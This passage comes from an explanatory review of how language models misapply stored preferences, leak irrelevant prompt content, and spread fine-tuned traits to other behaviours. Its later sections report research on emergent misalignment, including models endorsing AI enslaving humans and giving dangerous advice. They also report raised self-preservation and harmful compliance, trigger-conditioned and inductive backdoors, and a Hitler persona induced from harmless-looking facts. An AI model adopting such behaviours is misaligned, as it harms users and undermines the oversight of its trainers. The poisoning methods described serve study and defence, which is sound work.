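| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9% | 22.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1% | 57.4% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

Some of the most capable models available show a gap between choosing and writing that resembles the one in Gemma. Even for pairs where a model chose a suitable reply in both situations, it used the preference in both of its own written replies in 72% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. In the six models tested without the memory, the average score for use of the preference in out-of-scope replies fell from between 65 and 84 out of 100 to between 8 and 16, so the stored text causes most of the effect.

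However, choosing the right reply is imperfect evidence that a model can recognize when a preference applies. With the preference removed from memory, five models still chose the preference reply in 30% to 40% of in-scope situations and only 2% to 3% of out-of-scope ones, so the situations and replies must themselves reveal part of the answer. For GPT-6 Astra, the difference between the two rates was 57 points with the memory and 30 without it. The ready-made replies also include the option of setting the preference aside, which a model may not consider when it writes its own reply.

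A stricter prompt, which explained that a preference can be true without being applicable, helped much less than the prompt in BenchPreS did. With the stricter prompt, GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both written replies in 54% of pairs, down from 71%, and wrote two suitable replies in 26.8%, up from 17.9%. The prompt probably helped less because these situations require more inference. A letter to a tax office is obviously formal, but a model has to work out what the hiccups mean for the order.

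The labels in *PairPref* are also easier to dispute. GPT-5.5 wrote the pairs, and DeepSeek V4 Flash checked them and later judged the written replies. Two people agreed with each other on 99% of the scope labels in a sample of 200 pairs, but those pairs had revised situations, and the models were tested on a different version of the collection. In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee has just enough credit at a market for coffee from an urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and visiting another shop later. The judge counted this as a failure because the reply did not keep to what the user could afford at the market, but such a user might well prefer to wait.

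### When models misjudge the scope

Feng and colleagues found that models on RPEval often misjudge the scope of a preference even when they only have to label it "ignore", "support" or "dominate". GPT-5 identified 12% of the preferences that it should have ignored, GPT-4.1 28% and DeepSeek-V3 38%, while people identified 86%. On this evidence, the models fail to recognise the scope, rather than recognising it and then letting a bias override their judgement.

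Yet in Jang and colleagues' English translation of the same benchmark, Ministral-3-8B labelled 81% of the out-of-scope preferences correctly. An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to judge scope so much better than GPT-5, and the two studies used different prompts. Feng and colleagues' prompt described the model as a personalised assistant choosing an "answer strategy", and offered a middle option for uncertain cases. Jang and colleagues' prompt described it as an expert at judging whether preferences apply, and offered only two options. If asking models for an answer pushes them towards applying a preference, asking them to plan an answer might have a similar effect.

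Feng and colleagues' remedy supports this reading. The model ranks the three options twice, first by how closely the request matches what a user who intended that option would have written, and then by how plausible that intention is for somebody with this preference. The method picks the option with the lowest sum of ranks. A user who wanted strong rhythms at bedtime would probably have mentioned them, so "ignore" does well in the first ranking. With this method, GPT-4.1 correctly identified 70% of the preferences to ignore, up from 26% with a standard prompt, while its accuracy on preferences that should dominate the answer fell only from 92% to 90%. The model evidently had much of the necessary knowledge but did not use it when asked directly.

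Feng and colleagues also claim that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. They compared only four models, from three developers, and the results differ between tasks. In written answers, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly ignored 46% of irrelevant preferences, while the others ignored at most 7%. When the models only had to classify the preferences, it did worst.

The human result of 86% also limits what RPEval can show about any model. People who had not seen the official labels wanted to use about one in seven of the preferences that a model loses marks for using.

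## Irrelevant content that colours the answer

Users want a stored preference to influence at least some answers, but a word can also change an answer when nobody intended it as guidance. Gonen and colleagues described one such effect, semantic leakage. Given the prompt "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", GPT-4o answered "eucalyptus leaves". Instruction-following can't explain this spillover, because the prompt contains no instruction about koalas.

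### The leakage rate

Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 test prompts, each containing an irrelevant concept, and paired each with a control prompt that leaves the concept out. For the koala prompt, the control is "His favorite food is". They measured how close each answer is to the concept using an embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A pair scores 1 if the answer to the test prompt is closer to the concept, 0 if the control answer is closer, and 0.5 if they are equally close. The leakage rate is the average score as a percentage. If mentioning the concept had no influence, either answer would be equally likely to be closer, and the rate would be 50%.

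Suppose the model answers the control prompt with "pizza", and the similarity to "koalas" is 0.60 for eucalyptus leaves and 0.15 for pizza. The pair scores 1. It would also score 1 if the similarities were 0.16 and 0.15, so the leakage rate measures how often answers move towards the concept but not how far. Suppose the researchers then run the pair ten times. The test answer is closer to "koalas" than the control answer six times, farther away twice, and identical to the control answer twice. The leakage rate is (6 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 2 × 0.5)/10, or 70%.

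If the mention decides the comparison in a share s of the pairs and chance decides the rest, the rate is s + (1 − s)/2, so s is twice the rate minus 1. A rate of 70% therefore implies that the mention decided 40% of the comparisons, not 70%.

The researchers tested three GPT models and ten Llama models, usually with ten answers per prompt at each of four levels of randomness. They measured similarity in three ways, and the average rates ranged from 61% to 86%. For GPT-4o, the three measures gave 70%, 77% and 85%, so s could be between 41% and 70%.

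Two people who didn't know the experiment's purpose also judged which answers were closer to the concept. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, their judgements gave a rate of 67%, compared with 71% to 77% from the automatic measures. The effect is therefore real, but the automatic rates may be somewhat too high.

### Whom the fact concerns

Some of Gonen and colleagues' examples count against the explanation that the model is only drawing far-fetched conclusions from what a person likes, such as koalas. In one, a woman gives a man "the green light" for a project, and a day later he sends out invitations. GPT-3.5 described the envelope as "bright green to match the theme of the project", although nobody in the story had shown an interest in the colour.

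*Guilt by Association* tests the idea more directly, using 246 prompts in three versions. In the first, "he" likes koalas and the question is about "his" favourite food. In the second, both sentences name the same man. In the third, Henry likes koalas and the question is about Michael. If leakage came only from building up a picture of one person, the rate should fall to 50% in the third version. All nine models stayed well above 50%, and four leaked more when the names differed than when they matched.

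The researchers then looked for the same effect in gender stereotypes, using 124 concepts that people associate with women or men. The model had to give a person's likely gender after a direct mention of a concept, such as the person shopping at a cosmetics store, or an indirect one, such as the person walking past the store. For concepts associated with women, an indirect mention raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all concepts, the indirect shift was 73% as large as the direct one. In four base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions), the researchers also measured the odds that the next word would be "She" or "He". An indirect mention multiplied the odds of the stereotyped gender by about 1.9 on average, and a direct one by about 2.2.

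However, some of the indirect sentences do carry information about the person's gender. In one, somebody sees an online advertisement for the store. Advertisers choose who sees their advertisements, so a model could reasonably consider a woman more likely. The comparison would be cleaner if it used only sentences like the one about walking past.

Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, found a similar effect with pronouns. In one example, the prompt mentions a customer's car, using a male or female pronoun for the customer, and the model then has to choose "he" or "she" for the mechanic. The customer's pronoun predicted the choice better than gender stereotypes or any other feature the researchers examined. Repeating the last pronoun could explain much of this, but the dependence remained in 19% to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending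 on the model, after the researchers allowed for simple repetition.

Models evidently let a fact about one person affect their answers about another. Neither study tested whether the models could still identify whom the fact was about. Even a small model would probably identify Henry as the one who likes koalas, but it might still give Michael eucalyptus leaves. If so, it would have the information it needs to apply the fact only to Henry but fail to use it, as seems to happen with many stored preferences.

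### Do larger models leak more?

Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, expected smaller models to leak less because they might lack the capacity to learn the associations. The usual capacity hypothesis predicts the opposite, that spillover falls as capacity grows. Smilga tested four Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on Gonen and colleagues' 109 prompts and on 720 new prompts about colours. The smallest model generally leaked least, although the 3-billion-parameter model often leaked more than the 7-billion-parameter one.

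Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025) studied emotional tone in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* and came to the opposite conclusion about size. They call the effect expression leakage. A small Llama model continued one of their control prompts, "The painting reveals", with ancient civilisations and mystical creatures. When the sentence "She received an angry phone call" came before the prompt, the model continued it with "a dark secret about her husband's past".

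They measured the effect with a classifier that gives the probability that a text is positive, neutral or negative. A pair scores 1 if the classifier gives the added sentence's tone a higher probability for the test answer than for the control answer, and 0 otherwise. They tested 12 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on a set of human-written prompts and a larger set assembled automatically from web text. They also measured semantic leakage on the same prompts. Smilga had tested three of the same models.

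| Leakage rate in Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smilga, original prompts, BERTScore | 69% | 75% | 83% | 75% |
| Smilga, original prompts, SentenceBERT | 78% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| Smilga, colour prompts, BERTScore | 61% | 72% | 77% | 73% |
| Smilga, colour prompts, SentenceBERT | 61% | 70% | 80% | 66% |
| Köprü and colleagues, handwritten prompts, SentenceBERT | 87% | 78% | 79% | – |
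| Köprü and colleagues, automatic prompts, SentenceBERT | 91% | 87% | 79% | – |
| Köprü and colleagues, handwritten prompts, tone | 77% | 73% | 67% | – |
| Köprü and colleagues, automatic prompts, tone | 82% | 75% | 69% | – |

(BERTScore and SentenceBERT are two ways of measuring similarity in meaning.)

The difference between meaning and tone can't explain the disagreement, because Köprü and colleagues found that both kinds of leakage fell with size in these three models. The conflict nearly disappears in the best comparison, which is between the SentenceBERT results on general prompts. Smilga's rate also fell there, from 78% at 0.5 billion parameters to 74% at 3 billion. With 109 prompts and one answer to each, the standard error of a rate near 77% is about four points, so Smilga's figures in that row show no clear trend.

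The case for more leakage in larger models therefore rests on BERTScore and the colour prompts. The 3-billion-parameter model tended to repeat the colour it had just read. For example, when the icing on a cake was "tangerine orange", it made the candles tangerine orange too. On prompts that mention one colour and ask for another, its leakage rate was 84% to 87%, compared with 58% to 62% for the 7-billion-parameter model. On prompts that mention a colour and ask for something else, any conclusion about size depends on which measure one trusts. SentenceBERT gives all four models between 70% and 74%, while BERTScore gives the smallest 65% and the largest 88%.

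The smallest models also had low leakage rates because, as Smilga noticed, the two smallest often gave the same continuation whatever the prompt said. Whether the house was black, green, brown or orange, the 0.5-billion model had the woman see a tree in the yard. If the control answer is also the same, the pair is a tie and scores 0.5, so a model that always gives the same answer has a leakage rate of exactly 50%. It would score the same on this test as a model that correctly treated the sentence about the house as irrelevant.

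The same can happen with large models. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a word and asked for a short joke. It told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words. None of the models' short jokes revealed the word better than chance.

Köprü and colleagues' smallest models mostly leaked the most. Ties don't explain this, because the tone measure scores a tie as 0, so a model that repeated itself would seem to leak less. A weakness in the control might explain it. The control prompts have no opening sentence, and small models may react more strongly to any opening sentence, whatever its tone. Köprü and colleagues also collected answers to prompts with neutral openings, such as "I walked down the hallway", but left them out of the tone measure. Comparing angry openings with neutral ones would have separated the effect of tone from the effect of an extra sentence.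 The trend also has exceptions. On the handwritten prompts, the base Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters had tone rates of 73%, 75% and 74%.

Gonen and colleagues' original results cover a wider range of sizes. They allow four comparisons between Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their 70-billion-parameter counterparts, each on three measures. The leakage rate was higher in the larger model in seven of the twelve cases and lower in five, and it never changed by more than about five points. At these sizes, semantic leakage hardly depends on scale, and the disagreement below 8 billion parameters seems to come mostly from differences in prompts, measures and controls.

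### Copying and association

A leakage rate combines at least two effects, copying and association, which may change differently with model size. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated copying: models give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one, which the paper calls contextual entrainment. For example, putting the single word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes makes "Promotion" a more likely answer. Such tokens typically start with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and a mention can make them 10 to 100 times more likely. In association, a mention raises the probability of related words that aren't in the prompt, such as "eucalyptus leaves".

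Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured copying in models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They recorded how much mentioning a wrong answer in the prompt raised its logit, the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. When the prompt contained a false statement, such as that Munich is the capital of Germany, the boost fell from 9.69 in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest. When it contained a random word, the boost rose from 0.82 to 1.97.

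Logits are hard to compare because adding the same amount to every token's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the boost to the right answer removes this problem, and for random words the difference still grew with model size, from 0.73 to 2.18. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying from the prompt and at rejecting claims that conflict with what they know. A random word makes no claim for them to reject.

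Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured both copying and association in 20 models with up to 72 billion parameters. One of their prompts contains an opinion about having immigrants as neighbours, followed by a question about how important family is. They compared how likely the model was to repeat the opinion with how likely it was to give other answers. On average, mentioning the opinion made each token of its repetition about 50 times more likely in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and about 28 times more likely in one with 32 billion. Association, by contrast, was stronger in larger models. For answers that were neither in the prompt nor about the question, the mention made each token about 1.5 to 1.8 times more likely in the smallest models and 2.2 to 2.7 times more likely in the largest.

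These results could explain why leakage rates have no consistent trend with model size. If larger models repeat fewer of the words they have read but pick up more of the topic, the rate could rise or fall with size, depending on which effect a prompt encourages. But nobody has separated the two effects within a leakage test, and the copying studies also disagree. Kukreja and colleagues found that the influence of false statements fell steeply with size, while Liu and Chu, who used newer and mostly larger models, found that it rose slightly.

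*Can You Keep a Secret?* provides some support for this explanation. Its stories never contained the given word, so copying the word could not reveal it, and leakage grew with model size. A second model, asked to pick which of two stories went with a word, did no better than chance on stories by Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but was right 84% of the time on stories by a Llama model with 70 billion. The researchers had told the story-writing models to keep the word secret, which may affect large and small models differently.

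### Instruction tuning and requests to ignore

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning that teaches a base model to follow requests. In all five of Gonen and colleagues' Llama pairs, the tuned version leaked more irrelevant content into its answers than the base version on all three measures, although a few of the differences were tiny. They suggest that this training rewards specific, informative answers over generic ones, and an irrelevant detail is an easy way to make an answer specific.

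Köprü and colleagues found that tuning increased leakage of tone in five of six pairs on the automatic prompts, but on the handwritten prompts it increased leakage in two pairs and reduced it in three.

Tuning has the opposite effect when a question has a right answer. Liu and Chu put various statements in front of factual questions, and the accuracy of three base models fell by 26, 32 and 14 percentage points on average. The tuned versions lost only 15, 10 and 5 points. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) reports that emotional opening sentences mostly cause small changes in accuracy on tasks such as reasoning and medical questions. A question about a person's favourite food has no right answer, so even a slight influence from an earlier word can decide the model's response.

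Köprü and colleagues also tried telling the tuned models to ignore information irrelevant to the request. Depending on the model and prompts, the change in the rate for tone ranged from a fall of five points to a rise of 11, with no consistent pattern. By contrast, two sentences about leaving out unsuitable preferences had reduced Gemini 3 Pro's misapplication from 86% to 13%. Gemini is a far more capable model, but the tasks also differ. A nickname is clearly out of place in a letter to a bank, whereas a model completing a short text has good reason to treat the opening sentence as part of the story, and the instruction didn't rule that out.

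### Coherence and error

Leakage is supposed to mean more than the connections found in ordinary text. But the leakage rate compares the answer with one written without the mention, so 50% is the rate for a mention with no influence. A good human writer might well score higher, because readers expect neighbouring sentences to be related. People asked to continue the koala prompt would probably mention leaves more often than people given the same prompt without the koalas. None of the four leakage studies collected human continuations, so they don't show how much of the effect is excessive.

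Smilga argues that some of this leakage is useful. After a sentence about a house painted chestnut brown, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote that the woman saw a squirrel on the roof, which makes a better story than the tree she saw in the small model's version. In another case, the house was green and the model continued "She saw a" with "green house". This obviously refers to the house in the previous sentence, but the measure counts it as leakage.

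An apparently irrelevant sentence can also show what kind of answer the writer wants. Niu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its top answers included "love" and "football". When they added a sentence before the prompt stating that the primary language in Russia is Russian, its top answer was "Spanish". A model that ignored everything not needed for the answer would miss such cues.

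In the earlier example, the shop's customer needs directions from the railway's complaints office. A reply that begins "From the complaints office, turn left" is closer in meaning to "complaints" than a reply to a customer who hadn't mentioned the office. So is a reply that apologises for her bad experience. The leakage rate would count both as leakage, but only the apology is a mistake. To find out whether the shop's assistant has a problem, the manager would need both the leakage rate and someone to judge whether each reply suits the customer.

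## Training on one behaviour and testing others

If the shop's manager deletes a line from the prompt, that line stops affecting her assistant, but the effects of training stay in the model's parameters. If she fine-tunes the assistant to be more generous, she therefore needs to know what else has changed. Hunter and colleagues tested for such changes systematically by pushing models towards each of 24 traits in turn and measuring the other 23.

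### Twenty-four traits, four methods, three models

The traits include cooperation, agreeableness, spitefulness, narcissism and claiming to be sentient. The researchers brought out each trait with a system prompt, eight example answers in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 such answers, or reinforcement learning with a judge model's scores as the reward.

They worked with Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, which belongs to another family and has about 13 times as many parameters. The base model can't take a system prompt, and they didn't try examples in the prompt on Nemotron, which left 240 combinations. They excluded 24 of these because the targeted trait barely changed. Fine-tuning didn't raise agreeableness or care for the user in either assistant model, perhaps because both already showed these traits strongly. The fine-tuning results therefore provide little evidence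 about an assistant trained to be kinder to customers.

Hunter and colleagues define the spillover from trait A to trait B as

S(A → B) = (score on B after eliciting A) − (score on B before)

The judge gives each answer a mark s between 0 and 100, which is converted to a share p = (s + 0.5)/101 and then to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The score is the average of these log-odds over the test questions for B, divided by the standard deviation of the log-odds across the original model and all its elicited versions. If every answer moves from a mark of 50 to a mark of 75, the log-odds rise from 0 to 1.09. With a standard deviation of 2, the spillover is 0.54.

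The median ratio of off-target to on-target change, 0.27 overall, stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 for each method, for both sizes of model, and for base and assistant models alike. Stronger elicitation generally came with more spillover, but in only three of 237 runs did the other traits change more on average than the targeted one. (The 237 include 21 successful runs that pushed a trait down.)

On these figures, training spilled over to other behaviours at least as much in the 120-billion-parameter model as in the 9-billion-parameter one. But the two models come from different families, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from other differences between the developers' methods. The researchers also trained the models differently. One pass through the 50 answers had no measurable effect on Nemotron, so they used three passes, and they tripled its learning rate in reinforcement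 learning.

### Predicting which traits will change

Hunter and colleagues also tried to predict which traits would rise and which would fall. They scored each prediction by its rank correlation with the measured spillover, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Forecast of spillover from fine-tuning | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
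| A system prompt for the same trait, on the same model | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait, on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, from a description of the experiment | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in human personality | 0.32 |
| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |
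| The reverse experiment (train B, measure A) | 0.18 |

Spillover was more similar between models than between methods. With system prompts, the agreement between Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron was 0.83, even though they come from different families. With examples in the prompt, the agreement between models was lower, at 0.54.

Some of this agreement may come from the training data, since all three models learned from the same 50 answers per trait. If the cooperative answers were brusque, every model would have learned to be brusque. Two of the models are also versions of the same model, so the 0.71 is weaker evidence of a general pattern than the same figure from three unrelated models would be.

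The bottom row of the table shows that fine-tuning on one trait often changes another without the reverse being true. Training a model to be honest and humble lowered its narcissism by 0.59, but training it to be narcissistic left its honesty and humility almost unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the effect of training on A and testing B was a much better predictor of the effect of training on B and testing A, with a correlation of 0.56. The gradient formula suggests a possible reason. For equal small steps, it gives the same spillover in both directions, provided that training pushes on the same quantity that the test measures. The reinforcement learning runs meet this condition because the judge's mark is both the reward and the measurement. Fine-tuning instead raises the probability of 50 particular answers, and their wording can also shift other traits.

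Nobody in the study could forecast spillover from a description nearly as well as they could by training another model and measuring it. The forecasts were sometimes far off. For example, training for certainty lowered agreeableness by 2.2, while the forecast from human psychology was about zero. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona account is directionally correct but far from complete, since it doesn't explain why the method should matter.

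### Cooperation, harmful requests and drift

Several kinds of apparently harmless fine-tuning had effects that the models' trainers would not want. Training on cooperation raised compliance with requests to harm a particular person or group by 0.84, averaged over the three models, and raised punitiveness by 0.62. Based on human psychology, one would expect the opposite. Training models to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, and training them to reason from moral rules raised it by 0.57.

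However, a model's traits may shift whatever it is trained on. Hunter and colleagues call this drift, and measure it for each trait as the average spillover from fine-tuning on all the other traits. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56. Much of the 0.84 might therefore have nothing to do with cooperation, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because the 0.84 is an average over three models. Cooperation training also lowered care for the user by 0.52. Drift could explain all of that drop, since it lowered the same trait by 0.99 in Qwen3.5-9B.

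Qwen3.5-9B drifted towards its base model. Across the 24 traits, the direction and size of the drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the assistant. Part of this could be a general pull towards the middle of the scale, but the correlation was still 0.72 after the researchers allowed for that. They suggest that almost any fine-tuning undoes some of what the developer taught the assistant. If so, the shop's fine-tuned model might become less careful because it has lost some of its original training, even if the staff's conversations taught it nothing about carelessness.

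A return to the base model can't be the whole explanation. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B-Base, a base model with no assistant training to undo. They fine-tuned it on 24 different traits in separate runs and compared how its hidden states shifted. All 276 pairs of shifts had a positive cosine, and a direction common to all of them made up about half the length of each.

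Fine-tuning on neutral control data, meant to show no particular trait, raised Qwen3.5-9B's compliance with harmful requests by 0.15 and lowered its care for the user by 0.34. These shifts are in the same direction as drift but about a quarter to a third as large. Either the trait data had more in common than the researchers intended, or training towards any strong trait disturbs a model more than training on bland answers does.

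In another early experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary answers written by three other models. Its traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers when that model was Qwen3-8B (a correlation of 0.90) or GPT-4.1 mini (0.71). For a Nemotron model, the correlation was 0.38, which was no better than chance.

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar instability in a simpler measurement, the probability that a model names a given animal. Fine-tuning on data with no intended preference raised the probabilities for some animals and lowered them for others, and the probabilities that started higher fluctuated most. The shop's manager could make a similar neutral control by training her assistant on the same number of staff conversations about opening hours.

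Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so an individual figure such as the 0.84 could be partly due to chance, though the corresponding figure was positive in all three models. They also count changes between closely related traits as spillover, so their total overstates spillover into unrelated behaviour.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

The best-known case of spillover from training is what Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to claim that AI should enslave humans and to give dangerous advice to users who had not asked for it.

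The researchers measured this spillover by asking eight open questions unrelated to coding, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm and coherence, and the researchers discarded the incoherent ones. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time after the training and never before it. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1.

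Three controls narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code didn't show the effect, so it doesn't come from training on code as such. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without misbehaving broadly, whereas the insecure-code models typically still refused explicit requests for harm. Models trained on examples in which the user asks for insecure code didn't misbehave broadly either, and a remedy called inoculation prompting builds on this result. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than their content.

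Training data can make a model misaligned without containing anything recognisable as bad advice. In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. It often chose numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. They then removed the instruction and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4o on the sequences alone, and this copy also gave misaligned answers. Training on sequences from a model with no instruction, or with an instruction to be helpful, had almost no effect.

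The number-trained model misbehaved most when the researchers wrapped a question in the same format as the training data. Similarly, the insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when they had to write their answers as Python strings, and some models that had seemed unaffected became misaligned in this format. This spillover therefore weakens as the situation becomes less like the training, as one would expect if it comes from overlap between representations. A test with ordinary questions can therefore miss a habit that would appear in a format closer to the training data.

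Stopping training early doesn't help much. In an open 32-billion-parameter model, misaligned and harmless training runs began to diverge after about 40 steps. By then the model had started learning to write insecure code, but it was still improving, so it began to misbehave before it had fully learned the task.

Betley and colleagues had trouble separating the trained behaviour from its spread in base models. A base model trained on code answered every question with code, so they put the questions inside a small web application. One answer was a line of script that displayed "join my cult", which could count either as insecure code, the trained behaviour, or as broader misbehaviour. Base models gave misaligned answers more often than assistant models, but the researchers advise caution about the exact rates because of this ambiguity. Since the effect appears in base models, it does not depend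 on the developers' assistant training.

The researchers also trained models that misbehaved only when a particular trigger, such as a certain word, appeared in the user's message. This is evidence against the capacity hypothesis for models of this size, because it shows that they can learn to confine bad behaviour to a narrow condition when the training data require it, which the plain insecure-code data did not.

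### How firm the misalignment rates are

Misalignment rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* criticises the usual test for relying on a few questions, one judge and fixed thresholds, and for sometimes confusing misalignment with lost ability. It measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately in eight open models and reports that models with similar overall rates can behave very differently. For example, two models could both score 20% even if one mostly deceives and the other mostly gives dangerous advice.

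Fine-tuning on harmless data can also produce some misaligned answers. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, reports fine-tuning on two sets of unusual but harmless preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological. On the same eight questions, 5.88% of coherent answers counted as misaligned after the aesthetic training and 4.52% after the scatological training. The paper cites a rate of 4.01% from another study that used deliberately bad code. Researchers therefore need a neutral control before attributing a rate near 5% to malicious data. Betley and colleagues found much higher rates, 20% and 50%, and the rates in their own controls were close to zero.

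*An Emergent Mirage* also reproduced broad misbehaviour from narrow training, but found that the effect was very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. This makes the effect harder to predict, but no less of a problem for a developer whose data happen to trigger it.

### Archaic birds and the nineteenth century

Spillover this wide can also occur when the training data contains no bad behaviour. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on only 208 examples, each of which paired a request to name a bird species with a now-archaic name used in the nineteenth century. After three passes through the data, the model said that the United States had 38 states and described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

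Other small datasets had similar effects. Training on the old German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia made the model write as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Training it to name only Israeli dishes when users asked for a dish led it to give partisan answers to political questions. The model's features related to Israel in general became more active, but its features for Israeli food did not. A company training an assistant for an Israeli restaurant could easily produce the same data without any political intent.

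Betley, Cocola and colleagues explain these results in Bayesian terms. Let D be the bird examples, W the wide hypothesis that the assistant speaks from the nineteenth century on every subject, and N the narrow one that it does so only about birds. Then

P(W | D)/P(N | D) = [P(D | W)/P(D | N)] × [P(W)/P(N)]

Every training prompt asks about birds, so the two hypotheses predict the data equally well, and the first ratio on the right is 1. The posterior odds therefore equal the prior odds, P(W)/P(N), and training on ten times as many bird names would not change them.

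Betley, Cocola and colleagues suggest that the prior odds favour the broader rule, W, because GPT-4.1 was trained on many texts by people from the nineteenth century and none by people who wrote as if from that century only when discussing birds. This adds to the simplicity account a reason why one rule is simpler for a particular model. They present the explanation as speculation after the fact, and it didn't allow them to predict the results. They also cite an experiment with bad medical advice, in which confining the behaviour to medicine took a larger change to the parameters than letting it spread. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites a later analysis that also concludes that broad misalignment is easier to induce than the task-specific kind.

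*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) offers more direct support for the role of earlier training text. Its experiments first train a model on documents that associate two behaviours with the same character. Fine-tuning the model on one behaviour then brings out the other, even though training on the documents alone did not. If this also happens in ordinary training, the other behaviours affected by the shop's fine-tuning would depend partly on which kinds of people give discounts in the model's earlier training text.

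The same formula implies that a few examples from outside the scope should have a large effect. Suppose a model that followed W would give the modern number of states one time in 20, and a model that followed N would always give it. A single training example with the modern number then divides the odds of W over N by 20. A real model is unlikely to follow the formula exactly, but one experiment fits this prediction. Training on 90 individually harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography made GPT-4.1 take on his persona. When those examples had a distinctive format and the other 97% of the training data was ordinary examples, the persona appeared only in that format. GPT-4.1 could evidently learn a fairly arbitrary condition, as long as its training included both examples that met the condition and examples that didn't.

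Generalisation can also depend on chance. In another experiment, the model had to learn that a number hidden in a code indicated which American president to imitate. Across training runs that differed only in their random seed, the model either learned to imitate presidents it had never seen in training or failed completely. Results from single runs, including most of those in Hunter and colleagues' study, might differ if the training were repeated.

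### An early measurement with named chatbots

An experiment from 2023 measured much smaller spillover. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on descriptions of ten fictitious chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, for example, while Barracuda answers in French and Narwhal in Spanish. For Barracuda they also included examples of French answers. They then used reinforcement learning on prompts that mentioned only Pangolin, with the reward

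R = (positivity of the answer, from 0 to 1) + 10 if the answer is in German

After 500 steps, 88% of Pangolin's answers were in German. A control model that had not been trained on text about Pangolin answering in German didn't find the larger reward, and learned only to write more positive answers.

They then asked the trained model to answer as the other two chatbots. Both used more German than before, but the increase was about a tenth as large for Barracuda as for Pangolin, and smaller still for Narwhal. Berglund and colleagues call this "a small spillover", though they also write that the model tends to answer in German under other names, which sounds stronger than their measurements. Narwhal's use of Spanish rose from 0.01% to 0.15% of answers, although the reinforcement learning never rewarded Spanish. They think the model had also learned, very slightly, to speak whichever language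 its description calls for. Most people would count that as wanted generalisation, unlike the increase in German, which is clearly spillover.

This result may be compatible with the simplicity account, though it appears to count against it. The reinforcement learning contained no prompts for other chatbots, so "always answer in German" would have earned just as much reward, yet a small model mostly learned the narrow rule. The earlier fine-tuning had already taught it that a chatbot's name determines its language, which may have made the narrow rule easier to learn. Berglund and colleagues also penalised the model for moving far from its starting behaviour. The bird-name training had no comparable earlier fine-tuning, and all its prompts were about birds.

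### Reinforcement learning against imitation

The training method may also have limited how far the German spread. Suppose the shop's assistant already offers a discount in one of every ten replies to complaints. Reinforcement learning on replies the model writes during training, called on-policy data, can make those offers more common while keeping the model's own wording. Fine-tuning on staff conversations also makes the staff's greetings, spelling and sentence length more likely, and any of these could affect other answers.

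Research on forgetting supports this reasoning. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares four methods for teaching a model to answer science questions. Two were on-policy and two used fixed data, and one of each kind also learned from wrong answers. For the same gain on the new task, the on-policy methods preserved more of the model's earlier abilities, whether or not they used wrong answers. How much the model forgot depended on how far training had moved its answer probabilities on the new task, and on-policy training moved them less. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports the same advantage across several tasks, model families and model sizes, and also attributes it mainly to on-policy data.

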